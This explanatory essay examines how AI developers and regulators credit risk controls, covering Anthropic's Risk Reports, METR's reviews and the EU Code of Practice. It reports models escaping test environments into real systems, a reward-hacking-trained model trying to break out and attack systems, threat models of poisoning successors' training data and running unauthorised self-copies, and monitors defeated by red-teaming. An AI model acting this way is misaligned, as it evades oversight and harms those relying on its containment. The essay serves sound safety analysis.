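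So the gap probably caused little or no harm, but the February rating was still too low, because tens of thousands of poorly vetted people could use capable models without the main protection. Eleven months without known misuse is good news about the contractors but little evidence about the classifiers, just as the Nimrod's 30 years without a fire were little evidence about its fuel system. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* similarly argues that an eleven-month gap that also stopped the logging is not minor, whatever the outcome.

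Anthropic concluded from the discovery that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". As another example, the blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, which the company noticed only when it reviewed old records after the incidents at OpenAI. He still considers the August report a moderately positive sign, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all.

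The same doubt applies to exemptions that Anthropic grants on purpose. Some AI agents run without the classifiers and can browse the internet, so an attacker could try to hijack one by hiding instructions in a web page. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that anyone would get meaningful help with a biological weapon this way. One of its reasons is that if hijacking these agents were practical, criminals would already be doing it to get free computing, and as far as Anthropic knows, nobody has done so on a significant scale. The lack of known cases is some evidence, but only to the extent that Anthropic would have noticed the hijacking.

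## Anthropic's Risk Reports: present controls, future plans and outside review

Anthropic published the February rating that it later corrected in its first Risk Report. It introduced these reports with version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The new policy puts plans in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals that Anthropic hopes to reach. The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, estimate the risk from its models under the controls it already has. Version 3 also dropped the company's commitment to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable.

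### The end of the commitment to pause

At least on paper, the earlier commitment made training and deployment depend on measures that Anthropic had already implemented. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now commits unconditionally only to fairly modest measures, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. Stronger measures, including security that could stop state-backed thieves, have become recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will adopt them if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

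Anthropic mainly argues that if one company paused, less careful developers would take the lead and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. It also argues that the old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive controls or a pause.

Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report would not have the same effect if Anthropic called the risk too high in it but still justified deployment. Other companies copied Anthropic's policy and may now weaken theirs. But Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, partly because a footnote in the old policy let it lower its protections if competitors did not have similar ones. On balance,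 they prefer openness about this to a promise the company would not keep.

The argument about incentives has some force. A team that needs a low rating to release its model has a reason to give its controls too much credit, and Canadian departments have a similar reason when they are a few points short of the discount. If a high rating doesn't block release, Anthropic has less reason to understate the risk. However, an honest rating protects people only if somebody acts on it, and under version 3 Anthropic can publish a high rating and still release the model. If it justifies that decision partly by comparing itself with other developers, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company, must approve the report.

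### What the ratings include

For each category of risk, a Risk Report describes current mitigations in one part and future plans in another, called "Looking forward". In the February report's section on new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic listed only one current mitigation, continued monitoring of what its models can do, and mentioned classifiers as a possibility under "Looking forward". It rated the risk low, "but with substantial uncertainty", because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give enough help with such weapons. The possible classifiers did not lower the rating, and strictly speaking neither did the monitoring, since testing a model's abilities doesn't reduce them.

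Anthropic's reports give a "marginal" risk, which is what its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and an "absolute" risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Both take Anthropic's controls into account, and the reports do not estimate inherent risk, so a reader can't work out how much credit the controls received.

Anthropic describes the goals in its Roadmap as "ambitious but achievable" and promises to report whether it meets them. After a few years, outsiders could use the share of goals it met on time as the missing value of p in the residual risk formula. However, Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress, so it could raise the share by choosing easier goals.

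### Future controls in the Mythos Preview rating

Anthropic separated present controls from future plans less strictly in April. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that Claude Mythos Preview would act against its developers' intentions inside the company, for example by tampering with safety research. Anthropic estimated how likely the model was to attempt this and how likely an attempt was to succeed despite monitoring and security. It then considered six routes to harm and graded the factors that make each less likely.

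Anthropic gave credit for planned controls when it rated the present risk from two routes to harm. On the first route, the model would poison the training data of its successors. Anthropic listed "Future, improved risk mitigations" among the mitigating factors because the poisoned data would have to get past later checks, which Anthropic expects to be stronger than today's. On the second route, the model would keep an unauthorised copy of itself running on Anthropic's systems. Anthropic argued that such a copy would eventually face future safeguards too.

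This is easier to defend than crediting the bank's unfinished classifier. Poisoned data causes harm only after Anthropic has trained another model on it, so the checks that matter are the ones in use by then. The bank's classifier, by contrast, would be missing during the conversations it was supposed to check. But a better check may still arrive late or not work, so an assessor has to give it less credit to account for both possibilities.

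Anthropic graded the future checks as a weak factor. It also relied on data checks already in use and on having seen essentially no sign that the model was inclined to corrupt a successor, so the overall rating probably did not depend on the future checks. Anthropic could have shown this by also giving the rating without them. It could also require the better checks to be working before it trains a successor.

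Anthropic acknowledged gaps in the evidence for its existing controls. Its monitoring was partial, and it had not evaluated how well its staff investigate incidents. In one exercise, it trained a model to misbehave. Its alignment audit, the set of tests meant to reveal such behaviour, missed the problem, but its monitoring detected it. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic corrected a passage about its monitoring of training to clarify that testers had attacked one key component, not the full system. The original wording could have led readers to give the whole system credit for that test.

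### "Very low", if mitigation speeds up

Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company thought the model was its best aligned so far, but also much more capable and more often left to work alone. It concluded that it would have to speed up its work on mitigations to keep risks low.

The two statements are compatible because the rating describes one model and the warning concerns later ones. Under the formula, keeping the same controls would not be enough. If a new model triples the inherent risk and the controls still stop 90% of the harm, the residual risk also triples. To keep it steady, the controls would have to stop about 96.7% of the harm, cutting the share that gets through by two thirds.

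Critics disputed the next sentence, whose original wording they took to mean that Anthropic had an achievable path to keeping risk low in general. One replied that nobody had such a path if AI advanced as fast as Anthropic expected. This critic saw no plan with more than a 10% chance of keeping the existential risk from Anthropic below 2%, and wanted the company to describe future risk more accurately or, failing that, to say nothing about it. Anthropic answered that it had meant only the kinds of failure already found in Mythos Preview. On 10 April, Anthropic narrowed the sentence to those failures, and it now claims a path to "significant improvement" on them.

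The objection did not affect the rating of Mythos Preview. But when a hopeful sentence about future work directly follows the words "very low", it can reassure readers about risks that nobody has assessed.

### Sixteen employees and an answer of "under 50%"

Another February rating, "very low" for the risk from automated research, depended on what Opus 4.6 could not do. The main evidence was a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this evidence in detail.

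The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so sixteen people who each put the chance at 40% would have given the same result as sixteen who put it at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%", or letting people enter any percentage.

Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Three thought such a replacement likely and two thought it already possible. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though it had read only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also followed up only on the higher answers, so if any of the other 11 participants had misread the question and answered too low, the error would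 have gone unnoticed.

METR also thought the question was too narrow. AI that ran every experiment while people chose the direction could speed up research dangerously without completely replacing anyone.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without a credible report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of research. It called the evidence in the report "inadequate to establish this" and would probably have disagreed with the rating on that evidence alone. Most of those months of public use came after February, so Anthropic could not have considered them when it chose the rating.

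The survey did not test any controls, but an error in it would have mattered just as much, because Anthropic had few controls against this risk to rely on if the model turned out to be more capable than the employees thought.

### What METR found about the controls

In March, METR (2026) had published reviews of two versions of a separate report, on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage Anthropic's work. METR agreed with Anthropic's rating of that risk as "very low but not negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the first version, mainly criticises the alignment tests, which the model might have recognised as tests, and the thin evidence about the limits of the model's abilities.

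METR raised minor but familiar objections to the mitigations. Anthropic was reassured that Claude had no more access than a single employee would have. METR replied that Claude probably has far more places to look for a weakness than any one employee. Anthropic also expected staff or automatic monitors to notice if one copy of the model spread harmful instructions to others. METR pointed out that a text might look harmless to people and still influence both the model and the monitors. This would be a common-cause failure, because the same text would corrupt the agent and disable the control meant to catch it.

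METR also asked Anthropic to separate two claims it had combined: that somebody would notice harmful instructions if they spread widely, and that the result would not be catastrophic even if nobody noticed. Only the first claim justifies credit for a control, and tests of the monitors can support it. The second is about severity and needs different evidence.

METR recommended wider monitoring and deliberate attacks on the review processes. Anthropic then let a METR researcher spend three weeks attacking its monitoring, and it fixed some of the weaknesses the researcher found. METR (2026) later reported that the researcher had defeated monitors with modest effort, but judged that current models would find this very hard.

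### The limits of METR's independence

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the publication of either review but did not. METR reworded one point in the sabotage review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained its models, and redacted nothing in the other review. METR could say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would probably have noticed if a review had never appeared. In future, METR wants Anthropic to be able to redact reviews but not block them.

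Anthropic also saw drafts of the reviews and could revise its reports in response. METR therefore published two versions of each review, one of the report as first received and one that accounted for Anthropic's changes. This process probably improved the reports, but it makes the later reviews look milder. In the updated review of the research section, the complaint about the miscounted answer appears only in an appendix, and METR recommends reading the original.

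Anthropic didn't have to invite METR. Under version 3, it must obtain an outside review only if a model is "highly capable" and the report is "significantly redacted". Williams and Freund call the first condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but thezvi notes that it didn't for the August report. In a broader approach, the outsider writes the assessment. METR did this in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

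### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk of misaligned behaviour at least five times. The first of these ratings comes from a pilot report by Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025):

| Assessment | Rating |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025, pilot report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026, sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026, first Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
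| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026, second Risk Report | Low |

None of the ratings has a number attached, so readers can see that the risk rose but not by how much.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) attributes the August change to recent cybersecurity incidents. On 30 July Anthropic had disclosed that its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems three times during security tests. The tests ran in another organisation's environment, which was supposed to be isolated from the internet but was not. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of the institute's own tests, which deliberately gave the model internet access.

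The Next Web quotes Anthropic as writing that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but Anthropic raised the rating because it had become less certain. That was sensible, because the incidents showed that people had trusted a barrier without checking that it existed, and the same could be true of other controls. The incidents did not show that Anthropic's models were secretly hostile. Thezvi thinks "low" would have been right even if he had accepted all of Anthropic's central arguments.

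In the August report, Anthropic calculates misalignment risk much as in the residual risk formula, multiplying the probability of misaligned behaviour by the harm it would cause and by the share of that harm that controls would not prevent. Anthropic considers its controls "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophe even if a model were misaligned across a wide range of situations and nobody knew. Thezvi disagrees, arguing that misalignment that has escaped detection so far would probably escape the controls too. If, for example, controls stopped 80% of the harm from known problems but only 20% from undetected ones, an undetected problem would do four times as much harm as an equally serious known one.

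It is also unclear whether Anthropic found every incident. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) in the US Congress listed questions that the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review had covered, and whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. The letter gives 141,006 as the number of test runs that Anthropic reviewed. Thezvi had described that figure as the number of times Anthropic's models had unintended internet access, which would be far more alarming.

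### Sorting the measures of 31 August

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the response to the incidents. Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. The post covers finished work, unfinished work and intentions, often within a few lines of each other, so a reader has to sort the measures by the verbs:

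| Measure | State on 31 August | What limits the credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier that stops models trying to leave a test environment | Operating | No published success rate |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk internal security tests | Operating | Anthropic was still looking for weaknesses |
| Similar classifier for higher-risk training environments | Operating | Some environments needed an updated version |
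| Wider monitoring of agents inside the company | Operating | Covers most remaining use but not all |
| Safety practices for outside testers | Operating, according to Anthropic | Each tester has to follow them |
| Controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker protections | Being built | Not yet in force |
| Fixes for faulty settings found in internal tests | Being built | Not yet complete |
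| Safety practices for partners who use Mythos 5 | Being built | Partners already had access |
| Updated classifier for some paused training environments | Planned | Not needed while the environments stay paused |
| Independent review by METR | Planned | Could supply evidence but stops nothing itself |

The first five measures are implemented controls, but the post contains little evidence of how well they work. Anthropic explains that the first classifier is designed to block an action, end the task and alert a person. To provide evidence that this works, Anthropic would have to publish how many staged escape attempts the classifier stopped.

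Anthropic searched the records of recent internal tests. In tests that used its own isolation software, it found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits outside systems. This is some evidence that the isolation works, though Anthropic also found faulty settings that models had used. The result provides little evidence about environments run by other organisations, where the July incidents took place.

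Two of the unfinished measures show why it matters whether a control is already in place. Anthropic kept some training environments paused until the updated classifier was ready, so nothing depended on the unfinished control. But partners could already use Mythos 5, which runs without the usual cybersecurity safeguards, while Anthropic was still writing the practices they should follow. An assessment made at that point should have given those practices no credit.

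The best evidence in the post concerns an older control, the removal of training environments in which a model can earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments and then tested it in simulated security incidents. The model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. None of the publicly available models that Anthropic tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly. This comparison comes close to measuring a risk with and without a control, although a model trained on so many environments known to be flawed may behave worse than one trained on a few by accident.

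That control also depended on human reviewers, who sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed environments as false alarms and left the environments in use. As with an alarm in a chemical plant, the control deserves credit only if people respond to it correctly. To know how much it reduces the risk, Anthropic would have to count the flawed environments it removed, because some of those its monitors flagged stayed in training.

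## The European Union's Code of Practice: what must be in place before release

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce their models' large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a company may release a model only after judging the risk acceptable, but each company sets its own standard for acceptable risk. Most of the chapter's requirements concern mitigations the company has already implemented, though it does not explicitly rule out credit for planned ones.

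### Who the chapter covers

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the chapter on "systemic risk" in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Every company that signs it must consider four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the chapter applied to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, which then included every frontier model.

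The AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign the Code. Signing gives them a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, though the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed, that X had signed only the safety chapter, and that Meta had refused to sign. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

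### From risk tiers to a decision

A company that signs the chapter first writes a framework, a policy for managing systemic risk. For each of the four risks, it defines tiers, measurable levels based mainly on what a model can do. One tier might begin when a model can guide a novice through most steps of making a dangerous virus. At least one tier must be above the one the company's model has reached, so that the company has to think about controls before it needs them. The company also estimates when it will have a model in the next tier.

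Before releasing a model, the company identifies the risks, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must implement mitigations and repeat the assessment from the beginning. In the meantime it must withhold the model, restrict it or take it off the market, as necessary. The same applies if the company can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable.

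The Code requires the company to install the control before the assessment that decides release, which is the order the bank's release gate needed. The Code is less strict in another respect, because the company can express its risk estimate in words such as "moderate", and two companies could give the same rating to very different levels of risk.

### Where planned mitigations appear

The chapter mentions planned mitigations in a few places and implemented ones in many:

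| Part of the process | State of the mitigations | What the company must provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Framework, overall | Implemented and planned | A high-level description |
| Framework, for each tier | Whatever that tier would require | A high-level description |
| Action when risk is unacceptable | Implemented | Working mitigations, then a new assessment |
| Model Report, main part | Implemented | A description of every safety and security mitigation |
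| Model Report, outlook | Intended for future versions and models | A high-level description |

METR (2025) interprets the first row as requiring companies to describe how they will comply with the Code's commitments on risk assessment and mitigation. A plan in the framework therefore informs the Commission about what to expect, but doesn't lower the estimated risk of the current model.

The Code may leave a loophole in how companies decide whether a risk is acceptable. A company must take into account "at least" the results of its risk analysis, and no rule limits it to mitigations that already work. It could try to argue that a control due next month makes today's risk acceptable. This argument would be weak, because the company has to make sure the risk is acceptable "prior to proceeding". Readers are also meant to interpret every measure in the Code in light of its purpose, which is to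 assess and reduce systemic risk. It would still have been better to rule out credit for unfinished controls explicitly.

Security is the only area where the chapter expressly allows companies to introduce controls in stages. They can add protection as their models become more capable, but the protection in place must be adequate for the current model.

### The safety margin and the tests

The company must include a safety margin when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for doubt about mitigations, which people might circumvent, deactivate or subvert. It must also allow for improvements in the model after the assessment and for errors in the assessment, taking into account how accurate similar assessments have been. A company with records of its own past forecasts could use them to judge that accuracy.

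Suppose tests show that 5% of harmful requests get past a classifier and the company can accept 8%. If the company doubles the measured rate to allow for jailbreaks the testers missed, the result is 10% and it can't release the model, but if it adds only half the measured rate, the result is 7.5% and it can. The Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, and the company has to justify its choice. As in the bank example, a margin can't make up for a missing control.

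The company must also test how well its safety mitigations work, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them by further training. The more its decision depends on a mitigation, the more thorough the tests must be, and they should cover the chance that the mitigation will become less effective later. The chapter sets no pass mark. For security, it calls for simulated attacks, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and outside reviews where the company lacks expertise, though it qualifies each with "as appropriate".

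Outside experts normally have to evaluate the model too. A company can go without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then treat their absence as a further source of uncertainty. It also doesn't need them for a model that is at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

### The Model Report

The company explains its decision in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable, give details of the safety margin and state the conditions under which the justification would fail. It also describes the mitigations, including the limitations of the safety mitigations, and provides at least five random samples of the model's answers from each relevant evaluation.

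The report must also compare the risk with mitigations implemented to the risk when the model is "fully elicited", meaning that testers have brought out its full capabilities. If the testers use a version with few or no safeguards, this comes close to comparing residual and inherent risk. The AI Office could then see how much credit the company gave its controls, which readers can't tell from Anthropic's public reports.

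The company must also describe the versions of the model that it sells or uses and how their mitigations differ. This would include a version that outside contractors use without the classifiers, if the company knew about it.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the day of release, but it can let a company acting in good faith submit it up to 15 business days later. The company must then send an interim report justifying its conclusion that the risk is acceptable, but this can leave out the description of its mitigations and the test results. Officials could therefore have the company's conclusion for up to three weeks before they see the evidence. The company must still finish the assessment before release.

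A company must update the report if something materially undermines the report's justification, such as a serious incident or new tools for the model. It must normally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

### A security control that is two months late

Suppose a company has kept a model's weights on a few of its own machines. After launch it will run copies on thousands of rented servers, and it wants to protect them with confidential computing, a hardware feature that shields data even from people who control the server. The engineers will finish this two months after the planned launch. The company puts the chance of theft from the rented servers at 1.5% a month without the control and 0.1% with it. Its framework accepts a chance of no more than 3%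 in the first year. All of these figures are invented:

| Arrangement | Chance of theft in the first year | Within the limit? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented servers, control ready at launch | 1.2% | Yes |
| Rented servers, control two months late | 3.9% | No |
| Rented servers, control six months late | 9.2% | No |
| Own servers for two months (0.2% a month), then rented servers with the control | 1.4% | Yes |

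The Code forbids the launch in the second row. About three quarters of the 3.9% comes from the first two months, and finishing the control afterwards would not recover a stolen copy. The company can wait, install a different control that achieves the same objective by launch day, or begin with the few customers its own servers can handle, as in the last row. Even doubled as a safety margin, the estimate in that row is 2.8%.

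The company would be allowed to launch the model if the control belonged to a higher tier that the model had not reached and was not about to reach. It would then describe the control in its framework as a future mitigation. But if it expected an upgrade to push the model into that tier within weeks, it would have to make sure before launch that the risk would stay acceptable.

The Code leaves much of the rest to judgement. The chapter recommends confidential computing only "as appropriate", so the company could argue that its model doesn't need it. The company could also raise its limit from 3% to 5% shortly before launch, as long as it justified the new limit and recorded the change. The AI Office might object, but the Code sets no maximum that would settle the dispute.

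The company has less freedom to choose which attackers to count. Its security goal must cover outside groups roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. It must also cover insiders, including senior researchers and industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company. Some of these people would presumably count as the sophisticated insiders that Anthropic excluded from its own standard two months before the Code appeared.

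Postponing the launch works in this example because the extra risk comes from the rented servers. If the weights were already poorly protected on the company's own machines, a delay would not make them safer. The company would have to improve its security or stop the work that exposed the weights, because the rule on acceptable risk covers development and internal use as well as release.

### Article 9 and high-risk systems

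Article 9 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which the Act defines mainly by their use. The disability-benefit system in the Canadian example would probably qualify. The provider must reduce the risks until it can judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. The provider must also test the system before release against metrics and thresholds it set in advance.

The Code's approach resembles the standard for medical devices more than Canada's questionnaire, because a list of reported controls does not earn a fixed reduction in the risk score. Article 9 of the AI Act has the advantage over the Code of being law. However, it requires tests of the whole system, to choose suitable measures and check that the system performs consistently, while the Code addresses more directly how well the mitigations work and who might defeat them. Under both, the company is the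 first to judge what is acceptable.

Article 9 doesn't apply yet. Amendments to the Act postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

### How specific are the plans?

A regulator can use a plan for a future tier only if it is specific enough to check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve developers' published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

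A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. This suggests many of the missing commitments are feasible, since at least one competitor has already made them.

Stelling and colleagues want developers to pair each danger threshold with a measurable threshold for the controls, so that if a model can do X, the safeguards must achieve Y. The Code's tiers provide the danger thresholds, but for the control thresholds a company has to give only a high-level description. In many frameworks, companies instead promise to "develop" mitigations later, and for loss of control they mostly describe open research. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vague wording makes it hard to judge whether planned responses are adequate, or to tell later whether a company kept its word.

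If a company promised "appropriate safeguards" for the next tier in its framework, almost any safeguard would satisfy that commitment. If it instead promised a classifier that runs on every channel and blocks 95% of a secret set of test requests, the AI Office could check the classifier's coverage and effectiveness when the model arrived.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a written commitment may not match what a company does, that the criteria measure whether commitments are present more than how good they are, and that scoring involves subjective judgement. A developer with a detailed policy could therefore score higher than one with stronger controls but a shorter policy. The benchmark comes from a proposal whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the assessment. Anthropic's score of 34% predates the 2026 version of its policy, which dropped the commitment to pause.

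### Models in use before release

Companies often use a new model themselves before they sell it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Under the Code, a company must find the risk from such use acceptable, but the full assessment and the Model Report are due only before release. Until then, it can rely on lighter tests at points it has chosen.

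Maheshwari and colleagues offer a common format for reports on internal use that would satisfy the Code and two American laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A developer would write a report whenever it began to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In it, the developer would describe the safeguards and the residual risk, and argue that the model is safe to use. Maheshwari and colleagues also propose indicators for different combinations of risk factors and threats, and suggest that developers send the indicators about insiders to regulators confidentially.

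One report for three sets of rules would save work and make it harder to give each regulator a different account, though a shared format wouldn't improve the evidence. The report would also arrive early enough to affect the weeks when staff and AI agents use a model that nobody outside the company has assessed.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) summarises in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

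The AI Office used its new powers within the month to send formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set concerned safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. A company can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and the AI Office can carry out its own evaluation if the answers are insufficient.

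The summer break-ins raised a harder legal problem. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Code is clearer, because it applies to development before release and its security measures include sandboxes, which isolate a model from other systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code. But if the Act does not cover such incidents, the Commission might be unable to penalise the companies for breaking that part of the Code, which is voluntary.

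On 6 November the Commission sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were responsible, what had happened in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The companies' answers on this point would help officials decide how much credit monitoring still deserves.

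Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had no complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. Under the Code, a company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, so a company with poor monitoring can fail to notice an incident and still comply with the deadline.

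Virkkunen said that investigations were possible. By early December the Commission had not announced any fine or formal proceeding against a model developer over these rules, but only four months had passed and it had just received the companies' answers. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to "set the tone for years".

Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups asked European leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. The groups also pointed out that the most demanding obligations depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. For classifiers, officials could start by sending the kind of test request that would have exposed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms.
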